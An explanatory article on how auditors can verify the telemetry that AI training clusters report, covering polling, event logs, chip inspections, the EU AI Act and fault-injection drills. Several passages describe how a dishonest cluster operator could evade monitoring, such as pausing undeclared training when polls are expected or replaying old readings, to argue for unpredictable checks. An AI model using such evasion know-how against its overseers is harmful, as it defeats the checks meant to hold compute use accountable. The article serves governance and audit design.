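# Verifying the telemetry that AI training clusters report

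## What AI clusters report and what an auditor must confirm

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), connected so that they can work on one model together. The cluster trains the model by repeating one step thousands or millions of times. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data, the chips exchange results over a fast network, and the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A large run occupies its chips for weeks or months. Because the chips wait for one another at each step, one broken chip can hold up all the others, so the companies that run clusters monitor them closely. They do this by collecting telemetry, the readings a machine sends out about its own state, such as power draw, temperature or how busy a chip is.

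Engineers built this record for maintenance and billing. Governments took an interest in it once computing power, or "compute", became a yardstick for deciding which AI models need oversight. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for using compute this way. Advanced models need enormous amounts of it, and the data centres that supply it are hard to hide. Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy data or an algorithm. Chips and operations can also be counted, and few companies make or own the best hardware. TSMC alone produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The idea of enforcing rules on training by monitoring the chips themselves goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which modelled the scheme on nuclear inspections.

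The readings are hard to verify because they come from the party under inspection. The cluster's operator controls the chips, the servers and the database. The verifier, which may be a regulator, an auditor or a rival state, sees what the operator passes on.

### The path of one reading

A GPU's power reading starts at a sensor on the circuit board, which measures the current and voltage going into the chip. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the GPU, converts those samples to watts, often after averaging them over a short interval. The driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU, fetches the result, and NVML, NVIDIA's library for reading a GPU's built-in counters, makes it available to other programs. On each server, a collector program reads the value at regular intervals, adds a time stamp and the chip's identity, and sends it to a central database.

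After this point, summaries gradually replace the individual readings. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs with nine counters each, read once a second, produces about 7.8 billion readings a day. Storing them all for months is expensive, so databases commonly replace old readings with averages over minutes or hours. Staff then add up the chips and convert the total into chip-hours (one AI chip in use for one hour), from which they can estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run used. The regulator may receive a single figure, such as 10^25 FLOP.

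Every link can fail by accident. A sensor can drift, a driver update can change the meaning of a counter, or a collector can fail to restart after a reboot, and the database then records the gap as zero. For example, if a run used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP but the collectors on 8% of the servers were not running throughout, the sum would be 0.97 × 10^25, below the 10^25 threshold in European law.

Averaging also removes information that a verifier may want. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) identifies training from the rhythm that its repeated steps create in a facility's power draw. The paper's reported accuracy depends on a meter that takes at least two samples a second, so a five-minute average, though adequate for a monthly energy bill, is too coarse for this method.

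The chipmaker writes the firmware, but the operator has physical possession of the chip and runs everything downstream. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful adversary can modify or virtualise the hardware. Signing each reading with a key inside the chip would protect it on its way to the verifier, but would not help if the reading was already wrong at the sensor.

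### Event reports and polled readings

Telemetry reaches the database in two ways, which fail differently. One is the event report, a message that a system sends only when something happens. For example, when a GPU stops responding on its connection to the server, NVIDIA's driver writes error Xid 79, "GPU has fallen off the bus", to the server's log. The GPU can't send that message without a connection, so the driver has to detect the loss. If the whole server has crashed, there may be no driver running to write the error.

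Polling means asking a device for its state at chosen times. In a typical case, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a monitor reads nine NVML counters from each GPU once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in and out. Polling them does not measurably slow the workload. Collecting finer detail adds far more overhead. The same paper reports that a rival scheme, which uses a debugging tool to read performance counters, has an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% of the running time, which no operator would accept on a production cluster.

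A log with no event reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that the component that should have sent them has failed. Polling helps here because an unanswered poll indicates a problem. However, polling can miss brief events. A power spike that lasts a fifth of a second can fall between two readings taken a second apart, while an event report with a suitable threshold would have caught it.

### What the auditor has to confirm

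An auditor with a cluster's telemetry on the desk needs answers to three questions.

1. Does the alarm fire when it should?
2. Is the reported value accurate?
3. Is the record complete and authentic?

Telemetry that passes one of the auditor's checks may still fail the others. A power sensor may be accurate to the watt while its alerts go to a mailbox nobody reads. A cluster may have working alarms and accurate readings for every chip in its inventory, but the inventory may omit 2,000 chips in another hall. Readings are authentic if they came from the stated chip at the stated time and nobody altered them afterwards. Accurate readings can fail this test, for example if an operator replays last Tuesday's power readings as today's.

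Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguish two kinds of non-compliance. A company may under-report the compute used for a model it has declared, in which case the reported value is wrong. Or it may fail to declare the training run, in which case every number it files may be correct.

Each of these problems can arise from an honest failure or from deception. A collector that crashes on 1% of servers will crash on about 1% during an audit, so a random sample gives a fair estimate of the crash rate. A dishonest operator, however, can behave well while being audited, so a test provides evidence about deception only if the operator cannot know when it is happening or which chips it covers.

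An operator can also deceive the verifier before monitoring starts. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor on recordings of the current a GPU draws during permitted work, so that it would flag anything different. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier makes those recordings, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. It can then fail silently, missing hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work, so nobody has a reason to look again.

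Shavit treats the operator as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The checks therefore need only make cheating likely to leave evidence. Refusing to cooperate with the checks also counts as evidence, much as it would in a financial audit.

"Likely" needs a number, and in fact it needs two. The detection rate is the share of real cases that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is how often it flags permitted activity. For training runs that the operator makes no effort to hide, Kimpson and colleagues report a detection rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on simulated data-centre power. Applied to 50 cases of undeclared training and 1,000 cases of permitted work, those rates give:

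| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 48 detected | 2 missed |
| Permitted work only | 10 false alarms | 990 correctly passed |

The top row gives the detection rate (48 of 50), and the bottom row gives the false-alarm rate (10 of 1,000). The chance that a particular alarm is real also depends on how common cheating is. Here 48 of 58 alarms are real. With one cheater and a thousand honest cases, the same monitor would produce about ten false alarms for each true one, and the verifier would need a way to check alarms with little effort.

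The time unit of a false-alarm rate also matters. At a single site, a rate of 1% per day means about one wasted investigation every hundred days, while 1% per five-minute window means nearly three a day.

### Shavit's proposal

Shavit's scheme treats deception as the normal case and starts from a comparison with uranium. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb fuel, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 inspectors check which one a country is producing. Similarly, the same AI chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

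In Shavit's design, the firmware interrupts each chip at random moments and copies the portion of the model's weights that the chip holds in memory. The timing is random because an operator who knew it could swap in fake weights just beforehand. The operator stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would match. The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and must show that the training it describes produces the hashed weights. The verifier tracks chips from the factory onwards to know which ones exist and who owns them.

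The chips could send these logs to the verifier remotely, along with an attestation, which is a cryptographically signed statement of what hardware and software is running. The signing key is held in the chip. Shavit expects this to deter most operators but not the strongest ones, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections. Most of these attacks damage the chip, and an inspector can find the damage, so inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. They would confirm each chip's serial number, which shows that the operator still has it, then compare the logged fingerprints with the declared runs and look for tampering.

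How many chips must they visit? Say the rule covers runs above H FLOP, and the operator owns C chips that can each perform *a* FLOP per day. A run lasting T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, which is a fraction H/(aTC) of the stock. If a chip takes snapshots at random, *f* per day on average, the chance that it took at least one in a monitoring period of M days is 1 − e^(−fM). Multiplying the two gives the chance q that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run:

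q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fM))

If inspectors check s chips, the chance that every inspection misses the run is (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier therefore needs about log(1 − p)/log(1 − q) inspections in total, spread across the run's monitoring periods.

With one snapshot every ten days, a 30-day period and a target of 90%, an operator with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would face about 770 inspections a year for runs of roughly 10^25 FLOP. An operator with ten million chips would face about 77,000, because the same run would take up a smaller share of its chips. Shavit estimates that covering the whole world would take 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

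The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, H. A snapshot from the first H operations does not prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped there. A larger problem is that the firmware has no simple way to tell AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing. Until someone solves that, operators must be allowed to exempt some chips, and the guarantee then extends only to the chips they agree to have monitored. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that the necessary technology did not yet exist and that a full version would take a concerted worldwide effort.

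For now, verifiers have only the records that clusters already produce. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a cloud company's billing data show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and whether a fast network connected them. That is enough to tell whether the customer could have trained a model of a given size. Establishing whether the customer did so is harder, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classifying workloads by methods that resist gaming as an unsolved problem.

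### What the law requires now

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. According to Erben and colleagues, it also required them to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

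The European Union's AI Act requires less. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* gives the provider, the company responsible for the model, two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model crosses the threshold or after it becomes clear that it will. The notification must include the information needed to demonstrate this. It is an event report in the terms used above, and it has the same weakness. The absence of a notification may mean that no model has crossed the threshold, or that a provider has not reported one that did.

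Article 91 of the Act also gives the Commission something like polling, since it can demand documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine providers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, with access to source code and help from independent experts if necessary. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models give the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

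The European Commission nevertheless calls informal compliance dialogues its first tool of choice. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the subjects of those requests as safety and security, external evaluations, monitoring of models already on the market, and copyright, but not training compute.

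None of these provisions requires anyone to test the telemetry. The Act regulates models through their providers, who may rent chips from a cloud company and never see the raw readings. Annex XI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires providers to document a model's compute, training time and "known or estimated" energy consumption. If the energy figure is unknown, the provider may calculate it from the compute, but then it can't be used to check the compute. Providers may also estimate the compute itself, and PPC Land reports that their methods must be accurate to within 30%. The 8% that went missing with the failed collectors would fall within that margin.

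The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs how evaluations work, comes closest to the hardware. Its Article 2 allows the Commission to request access to model weights, to the system's state and to the infrastructure that hosts a model. This access is for evaluating the model, and hosting a finished model differs from training one. The article mentions logging only once, to let the Commission have a provider switch off any logs that would record the evaluators' activity.

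Erben and colleagues write that a regulator can check a provider's figures for contradictions, but that this will not expose a fraud whose figures are consistent, because direct verification would require the regulator or a third party it trusts to have access to the hardware. Under Article 91 the Commission could probably ask an operator that is also a provider for the results of its last alarm test, but nothing obliges the operator to have run one.

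## Finding missed events by polling

Since a failed reporter leaves no entry, an auditor can't tell from an event log how many errors are missing from it.

In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup, which makes software for running clusters, analysed 55 days of telemetry from 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs that were training a large language model. Its engineers investigated 14 stoppages and traced 21 failures. Ten had produced an Xid error from NVIDIA's driver. Of the eleven that had not, three were GPU hardware failures, four were servers that had become slow, and four had no known cause. An auditor with only the Xid log would have counted fewer than half the failures. The true share may be lower, because the engineers started from stoppages and would have missed any failure that didn't cause one.

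One GPU on this cluster kept swapping failing rows of its memory for spare ones, slowly at first, then so fast that the count passed 200 within a week. The hardware corrects errors of this kind, they trigger no Xid, and NVIDIA advises that operators can ignore them. Eventually the server could no longer detect the GPU, still without an Xid, and staff replaced it. Its error log was empty, like a healthy GPU's, but polling the count of swapped rows would have shown the increase.

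### How event reports get lost

Reports can go missing at every stage between the GPU and the person on call, without anyone cheating.

A collector may miss GPU events because it is not running. A program has to request events from NVML, and NVIDIA's *Event Handling Methods* warns that NVML does not record events from before the request. If a collector crashes at 02:00 and restarts at 02:10, it never receives an error from 02:05. Running totals help only partly. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes GPU readings to monitoring systems, can keep a total of Xid errors, but according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, that total returns to zero whenever the exporter restarts or reloads its settings. It also has no entry until the first error occurs, so a GPU without errors looks the same in the database as a GPU whose errors nobody is counting. NVIDIA added the totals in July 2026, according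 to its *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* (2026), and operators have to switch them on.

Events also wait in buffers until a program collects them, and a full buffer loses some. The exporter's standard Xid reading holds only one error. Datadog, a monitoring company, lists it as the "value of the last XID error encountered", so if two errors occur between readings, the database receives only the later one. One of Lablup's servers logged Xid 79 (a GPU off the bus) and Xid 94 (a memory error) in a single failure. If both had occurred within one of Lablup's 30-second collection intervals, this reading would have kept only one of them. The documentation of nvml-wrapper, a third-party library for using NVML, describes a related problem: when several errors occur before a program asks for them, it gets the right number of errors, but all are labelled as the last type seen.

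After that the message has to reach someone. Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that watches the main one. OpenBMC is open-source firmware for these controllers, and its code history mentions a policy of giving up on an event after a set number of failed delivery attempts. GPUAlert is a tool that emails the owner when a training job dies. If the mail server is down, it records the problem in a local file and carries on. Agarwal and Ekbal (2026) defend this choice in *GPUAlert* because a mail fault should not make a successful job look like a failed one, but it means that an owner waiting for an email receives nothing.

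A threshold that suits maintenance can be wrong for an audit. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM looks for slow links inside its servers. A program tests each link every hour, and an alert fires only if the average of 12 samples falls below a limit. IBM uses the average because single tests compete with customers' jobs for the link and raise false alarms. Suppose the limit is 3.4 gigabytes per second, and a link that normally carries 12 drops to 1 for nine hours. The average is (3 × 12 + 9 × 1)/12 = 3.75, so no alert fires. This matters little to IBM, which is looking for links that stay slow until someone resets them, but an auditor interested in a nine-hour event would need a different rule.

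Operators also suppress some alerts to reduce their staff's workload. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that predicts GPU failures from telemetry. It issues a warning only if several recent risk scores exceed a threshold, and then blocks further warnings about the same GPU and fault for a set period. For one type of memory fault, the system caught 42% of failures with the first rule and 69% without it. The rule was still worthwhile for ByteDance, because staff have to do an inspection for each warning, and without the rule the share of warnings that were correct fell from 61% to 29%. An auditor who wants to know what the system detected should therefore ask for the risk scores as well as the warnings.

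Finally, a report can have the wrong time on it. GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, keeps a catalogue of incidents whose dates may be the day of the failure or the day somebody noticed it. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026) reconstructed five incidents in which GPUs had dropped off the bus, and the catalogue dated two of them a day late. Similarly, if a server's clock runs two minutes slow, an auditor comparing its error log with power readings will match the error to the wrong minute.

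Gaps in the polled record are just as easy to miss. At ByteDance, some counters disappear for days, and the prediction system fills the gaps by linear interpolation and records which values it filled in. Without that record, three days of missing data would look uneventful. Göttingen's archives also had gaps, and the researchers had complete telemetry for 15 of the 69 GPU incidents in the catalogue.

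### Heartbeats, sequence numbers and a permanent alert

A heartbeat is a message sent at fixed intervals, so its absence shows that the sender has stopped reporting. Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers, includes one. *Heartbeat Event Message Registry* (2026), published by DMTF, the industry body that maintains Redfish, specifies that a server sends the heartbeat only if the subscriber requested it when subscribing, so an auditor should check that the subscription includes it. Redfish also has messages for starting up and shutting down, and a start-up message with no shutdown message before it points to a crash.

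The receiver must decide how many missed heartbeats count as an alarm. Say servers send one every five minutes and the receiver waits for three misses. It then learns of a crash 10 to 15 minutes later. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, three in a row go missing by chance about once in a million. A cluster of 10,000 servers sends 2.88 million heartbeats a day, which gives roughly three false alarms daily. Waiting for only two misses would give nearly 290. (Real losses come in bursts, for example when a network switch fails, so an operator should measure this before fixing the rule.)

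A heartbeat shows that the sender is running, but messages can still be lost in transit, so the sender numbers its event reports. A verifier who receives numbers 411, 412 and 415 knows that two are missing and can request them again. Losing the latest report leaves no gap until another arrives, so each heartbeat should include the latest event's number. The sender must also keep its count across restarts. If reports aren't numbered, NVIDIA's Xid totals are a rough substitute. If the total rises from 4 to 7 while the log gains one entry, two reports are missing, though a restart erases this evidence.

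The remaining link to check is the one between the monitoring system and a human. Prometheus, a common open-source monitoring system, is often set up with an alert called Watchdog. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* shows that its condition is the number 1, which is always true, so the alert fires continuously. An outside service notifies staff if it stops receiving the alert. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* lists a badly configured alert manager, wrong credentials or addresses, and firewalls as common causes. Red Hat treats any gap in this alert during its automated software tests as a possible outage, and one failed test recorded 51,187 interruptions.

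The Watchdog alert can test only the route it travels. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* describes a database product that sends Watchdog to a "null receiver", which discards it to avoid noise. That setup can show that Prometheus is evaluating its rules, but not that an email would get through. Watchdog also doesn't depend on any GPU, so it would keep firing if every collector in the cluster died. Missing telemetry can go unnoticed, as it did at Meta when sensors vanished from the monitoring.

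### Comparing polls with the log and the inventory

Göttingen's staff find most of their GPU failures by polling. Every 30 minutes, a health check on each server looks for each GPU's system file, asks the driver to list all GPUs, reads the fan speeds and runs a small test program. These checks can find failures that leave no error report. When a GPU dropped off the bus, its readings had usually looked normal until then, and the collector kept publishing readings for the remaining GPUs. However, the total number of readings fell. A server with eight GPUs and nine counters per GPU should return 72 values per poll, so a count of 63 means that one GPU is missing.

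Polling needs checking too. In June 2025 one server's GPUs vanished from the telemetry at about 07:30, and the half-hourly health check registered the loss only many hours later. Bidollahkhani and colleagues do not explain the delay, but they found it by comparing the health check with a second record. An auditor can make such comparisons routine:

1. Take the list of chips from purchase records and serial numbers. If the list comes from the monitoring system, a chip that stops responding may drop off it.
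2. Poll every chip on the list for its serial number, its state and its running totals.
3. Compare the changes in those totals with the event log, and with the server's own system log if possible. NVIDIA's DCGM tools have been able to read serious Xid errors from that log since version 3.3.7, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes*.
4. Find an explanation for every mismatch.

| Mismatch | Likely explanation |
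|---|---|
| Chip on the list, no response, no event | The chip or server failed and the report got lost |
| Chip responds, error total rose, no event | A message went missing after the collector |
| Event in the log, chip looks normal | The fault cleared, or two clocks disagree |
| Chip responds but is not on the list | New or undeclared hardware |

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many faults both methods missed. Suppose the log contains 80 faults, polling finds 60, and 48 appear in both. The log recorded 48 of the 60 that polling found, or 80%. If it recorded 80% of all faults, there were about 100. The two methods together found 92, so both missed about eight. This estimate assumes that the methods fail independently. A crashed server stops both at once, so the number missed is probably higher.

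The checks in the table miss some failures. In Lablup's four slow failures, the chips were present, responding and free of errors, and operators noticed the slow servers only by comparing training speeds between sessions. IBM addresses this by running tests as part of its polling. Light tests run regularly on every server, even alongside customers' jobs, while heavier ones run only when the server is idle.

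### How many polls are enough

Say polls come every T minutes and an event lasts d minutes, starting at a random moment. If d is at least T, some poll must fall within the event. If d is shorter, the event escapes when it starts after one poll and ends before the next, which leaves T − d minutes of possible starting times out of every T. The chance of catching it is therefore

min(1, d/T)

Göttingen's check, which runs every 30 minutes, would catch a six-minute slowdown 20% of the time. A GPU that has fallen off the bus usually stays off until someone intervenes, so the check should always catch it, on average 15 minutes late. This explains why such infrequent polling finds most GPU failures.

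Running totals let polling catch short events. A two-millisecond error that adds one to a total is still visible at the next poll, unless something resets the total first. Totals of errors or energy used are therefore more useful to a verifier than momentary readings.

Verifiers often care less about a single event than about whether something went on for a certain share of the time. The sum is the same as for Shavit's chip inspections. If a condition holds for a fraction f of the time, the chance that at least one of n independent random polls catches it is

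1 − (1 − f)^n

For f = 1%, 300 polls miss with probability 0.99^300, about 4.9%, and so catch the condition about 95% of the time. The number of polls needed for 95% is close to 3/f:

| Share of time the condition holds | Polls needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if 300 random polls find nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the condition held for less than about 1% of the time, or 21.6 hours in a 90-day quarter. If each poll also picks a chip at random, f becomes a share of chip-hours. An undeclared run on 5,000 of a cluster's 100,000 chips for 18 days of the quarter would use 1% of its chip-hours, so 300 polls would probably land on it at least once, though the auditor might not recognise it as training.

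Polls taken close together are not independent, so three hundred within five minutes detect little more than a single poll would. They would catch an unbroken 21.6-hour event about 1% of the time. Three hundred polls spaced evenly, one every 7.2 hours, would be certain to catch the same event. A regular timetable therefore works better than a random one for catching accidents, but it may catch nothing if the operator knows the timetable and wants to hide an event.

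### Why the schedule must be unpredictable

The best evidence on this comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit. Many monitoring sites use filters that are collected by hand, and each site costs about $41,000 a year to run if it samples daily and $21,000 if it samples every sixth day. The EPA let hundreds of sites sample every sixth day and published a calendar of the sampling days each year. It preferred a fixed cycle because random days would have been harder to administer.

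*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013. It used data from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning, regardless of the monitoring schedule, and measures how much sunlight particles block. Pollution was flat across the six-day monitoring cycle except on the monitored day, when it was 1.6% lower, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

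The gap was larger than average, at more than 7%, when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. On monitored days, cities were also about 10% more likely to start an air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. Zou takes this as a sign that local governments, which face the penalties, influenced the timing.

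The satellite measures a whole column of air once a day, which only roughly indicates what people breathe at ground level, but that imprecision alone would not produce a six-day cycle. The cycle was also absent where nobody had a reason to game the schedule, both around sites that sampled every day and around monitors that followed the six-day calendar but were not used to enforce a legal limit. After the EPA retired a six-day site, pollution rose on what would have been its monitored days and the cycle disappeared.

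Sampling more often helped, up to a point. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou did find a response where no daily monitor was nearby. But Oil & Gas Watch reports that a September 2025 study by the EPA's Inspector General found soot about 9% higher when every-third-day sites were offline, and about 4% higher when some daily monitors were down. The Inspector General found no sign of malice at any particular site. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a test for whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect bad air. An auditor can likewise check whether a cluster's unanswered polls bunch together at times when the operator had something to hide.

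An AI cluster can change its behaviour for an audit more easily than a city can. Training teams regularly save a run's state so they can resume after a failure. On Lablup's cluster they saved it about every 2.2 hours during most of the run, and reloading a saved state took a median of 31 minutes. An operator who knew polls came every sixth day could pause an undeclared run on those days and lose about a sixth of its time. The EPA's reason for a fixed calendar also matters little here, because software can poll at random times as easily as at regular ones.

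Some random schedules still let the operator predict when no poll will come. Suppose the verifier divides the quarter into 7.2-hour slots and polls once at a random moment in each. If the poll comes in the first hour, the operator knows that the remaining six hours are safe. The verifier can prevent this by drawing each waiting time from an exponential distribution. With an average wait of 7.2 hours, the chance of a poll in the next hour is then always about 13%, however long ago the last one came. However, this schedule occasionally leaves long gaps. An unbroken 21.6-hour event has a 5% chance of passing without a poll, whereas evenly spaced polls would catch it.

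### What polling cannot find

All this arithmetic assumes that a poll that arrives in time returns a correct value, but a broken counter can respond promptly to every poll with a wrong one. Some errors are obvious, such as the extremely high temperatures that an older version of NVIDIA's DCGM tools reported on some GPUs. Plausible errors are harder to spot. If a power sensor always reads 5% low, all 300 readings from 300 polls will be consistent, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Corrupted GPU memory can be just as inconspicuous. Gershon and colleagues describe jobs that kept running with no apparent fault while the memory gave wrong results. The quicker levels of NVIDIA's diagnostics did not detect the problem, and the level that did needed exclusive use of the GPU.

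An operator can also forge the answers, and a forged answer arrives on time as well.

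## Testing alarms with injected faults

Polling can show that an alarm missed an event only if an event occurred, so after a month without events an auditor still can't tell whether the alarms work. The usual test is fault injection, in which someone causes a fault on purpose, notes the time and checks whether the right alarm reaches the right person. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) covers 160 papers and code repositories on fault injection and the failures it imitates.

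In a drill, the auditor knows what the monitoring should detect. If someone makes a chip report a memory error at 14:05 and no alarm arrives, the monitoring has missed a known event. Pollution inspectors similarly test emission monitors with gas of known concentration. A verifier can test a detector of undeclared training by running a job that it should flag (a positive control).

### Where the fault enters the chain

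An injected fault tests only the parts of the alarm system that come after the point where it enters. The easiest test is to send a made-up alert, such as "GPU 5 on server 212 has fallen off the bus", straight to the program that distributes alerts. If the on-call engineer's phone rings, alert delivery works. The test takes a minute and can't disturb a job, but it would also pass if every collector in the cluster had failed.

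A tool can test an alarm by putting a false reading into the monitoring software. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) runs a background program on each server, the host engine, which keeps recent GPU readings in a cache. NVIDIA's *Error Injection* explains how to write false values into that cache. In one example, the user asks DCGM to report replays (data that had to be sent again) on the link between GPU and server, then injects a count of 99,999. Although the GPU had no such errors, DCGM reports a violation, and its health check gives a warning because the count is above eight per minute. The test covers the health check and every program that reads from DCGM, but it can't show whether the hardware, firmware and driver would have counted a real replay.

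AMD's *ECC Error Injection Testing* describes a similar tool for AMD GPUs, which injects memory errors through the program that exports GPU readings. That program polls the GPUs every 30 seconds, and another component checks their health at the same interval, so the cluster should mark the GPU unhealthy within a minute and stop sending it new jobs. An auditor can check both that the alarm fires and that the system meets this deadline.

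At the lowest level, someone changes the hardware itself, for example by making a network card count real errors, so every step from the hardware to the alarm has to work. An easier variant leaves the hardware alone and lowers the alarm's limit. In another of NVIDIA's examples, the user sets a temperature limit of 50 °C and runs a heavy workload. The GPU warms to 56 °C, then 60 °C, and DCGM reports both. The heat is real, so this drill tests the sensor as well as the software. It doesn't test whether the normal limit is sensible or whether anyone restored it afterwards.

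| Where the fault enters | Example | Links tested | Links not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert distribution | Made-up alert | Distribution, person on call | Everything earlier |
| Monitoring software | False count in DCGM's cache | Health check, collector, alert rule, person on call | Sensor, firmware, driver |
| Hardware, with a lowered limit | Heavy load and a 50 °C limit | Whole chain | The normal limit |
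| Hardware | Real errors on a network card | Whole chain, for that fault | Other faults |

Physical faults sometimes have no effect. Dunlavy, Papka and Lan (2026), in *BitIR*, flipped single bits in programs running on three supercomputers, one each with NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs. They made each change before the software for each maker's chips translated the program, so all three machines received the same fault. Intel's GPUs most often produced unchanged output, but when the fault did have an effect, they hung more often. NVIDIA's were more likely to crash visibly. AMD's sometimes crashed and sometimes gave wrong results with no error, depending on the program and the location of the fault. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that a fault had an effect before counting a silent alarm as a miss. The auditor also can't assume that a drill passed on one maker's chips would pass on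 another's.

### Choosing which faults to inject

No operator can inject every fault into every chip. The most detailed work on how to choose is *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by three Meta engineers and a doctoral student at Binghamton University. They began with 72,550 repair tickets that one AI platform, called Alpha, accumulated over four years at a very large unnamed operator. They divided the platform into four layers: hardware, firmware, the management software that collects telemetry and diagnoses faults, and the orchestration software that takes servers out for repair and brings them back.

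The fault crossed from one layer to another in 49% of the tickets. The 528 tickets that spanned all four layers took 36.5 days to resolve on average, compared with 5.5 days for tickets confined to one layer.

Next they drew a map of how faults spread. Each point on the map is a place where a fault can show up, such as a GPU, a network card or a health checker, and each arrow is a path from one point to another. On Alpha, they drew an arrow wherever two subsystems appeared together in at least 50 tickets, which gave 22 points and 34 paths. Two newer platforms, Beta and Gamma, had no repair history to work from, so they drew those maps from design documents and test plans. Then they counted how many paths the operator's existing pre-launch tests covered:

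| Platform | Existing tests | Paths covered by existing tests | Tests to cover all paths, new method (simulated) | Same, tests chosen at random (simulated median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 233 | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 10 | not given |
| Beta | 459 | 7 of 29 (24.1%) | 12 | 14 |
| Gamma | 384 | 5 of 20 (25.0%) | 9 | 11 |

Beta's plan had nearly twice as many tests as Alpha's but covered the same number of paths. The plans mostly tested hardware parts and whether the management software reported their failures. None of the tests targeted firmware or orchestration, and none followed a fault across layers. Adding one cross-layer GPU test to Alpha's 233 tests would have doubled its coverage from 7 paths to 14.

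The new method starts from a pool of candidates, made by pairing each of six fault types with each point on the map. It gives every candidate a score:

score = 0.4 × (how often this fault occurred in the past) + 0.3 × (share of the map the fault could reach) + 0.3 × (share of its paths still untested)

The engineers run the test with the highest score, mark its paths as covered, recalculate the scores and repeat. If a fault turns up somewhere they did not expect from the map, they add the new path to the map and add a few more tests around it.

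The coverage figures for this method come from simulation, so nobody injected those faults. On Alpha, a path counted as covered if old tickets showed that kind of fault spreading along it. On Beta and Gamma, the map itself came from documents. Full coverage in 9 to 12 tests therefore shows only that a short list of tests would touch every path on the map, which would hold even if every alarm on those paths were broken. Kulkarni and colleagues' own comparison also shows that Alpha's simulated tests exercised only three of the four layers, with no test of firmware behaviour.

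The map also depends on the tickets. One ticket can list two subsystems that failed independently, although counting only failures within 72 hours of each other removed only about 8% of the pairings and left the map unchanged. A more serious problem for an auditor, who cares most about silent failures, is that unnoticed faults have no tickets.

The table's comparison with random choice is probably the most useful result for a verifier. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes simply from testing across layers, and their scoring saves only two tests on each platform. It also puts the most damaging faults first, but an operator who knows the formula can predict the next test. A verifier who suspects deception would do better to choose cross-layer tests at random and accept the two extra tests.

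### Four faults on real hardware

The team then ran four of Gamma's nine simulated tests on real equipment. All four were "confirmed", meaning the path on the map existed. Some of the paths were blind spots, so a test could be confirmed even when the alarm failed.

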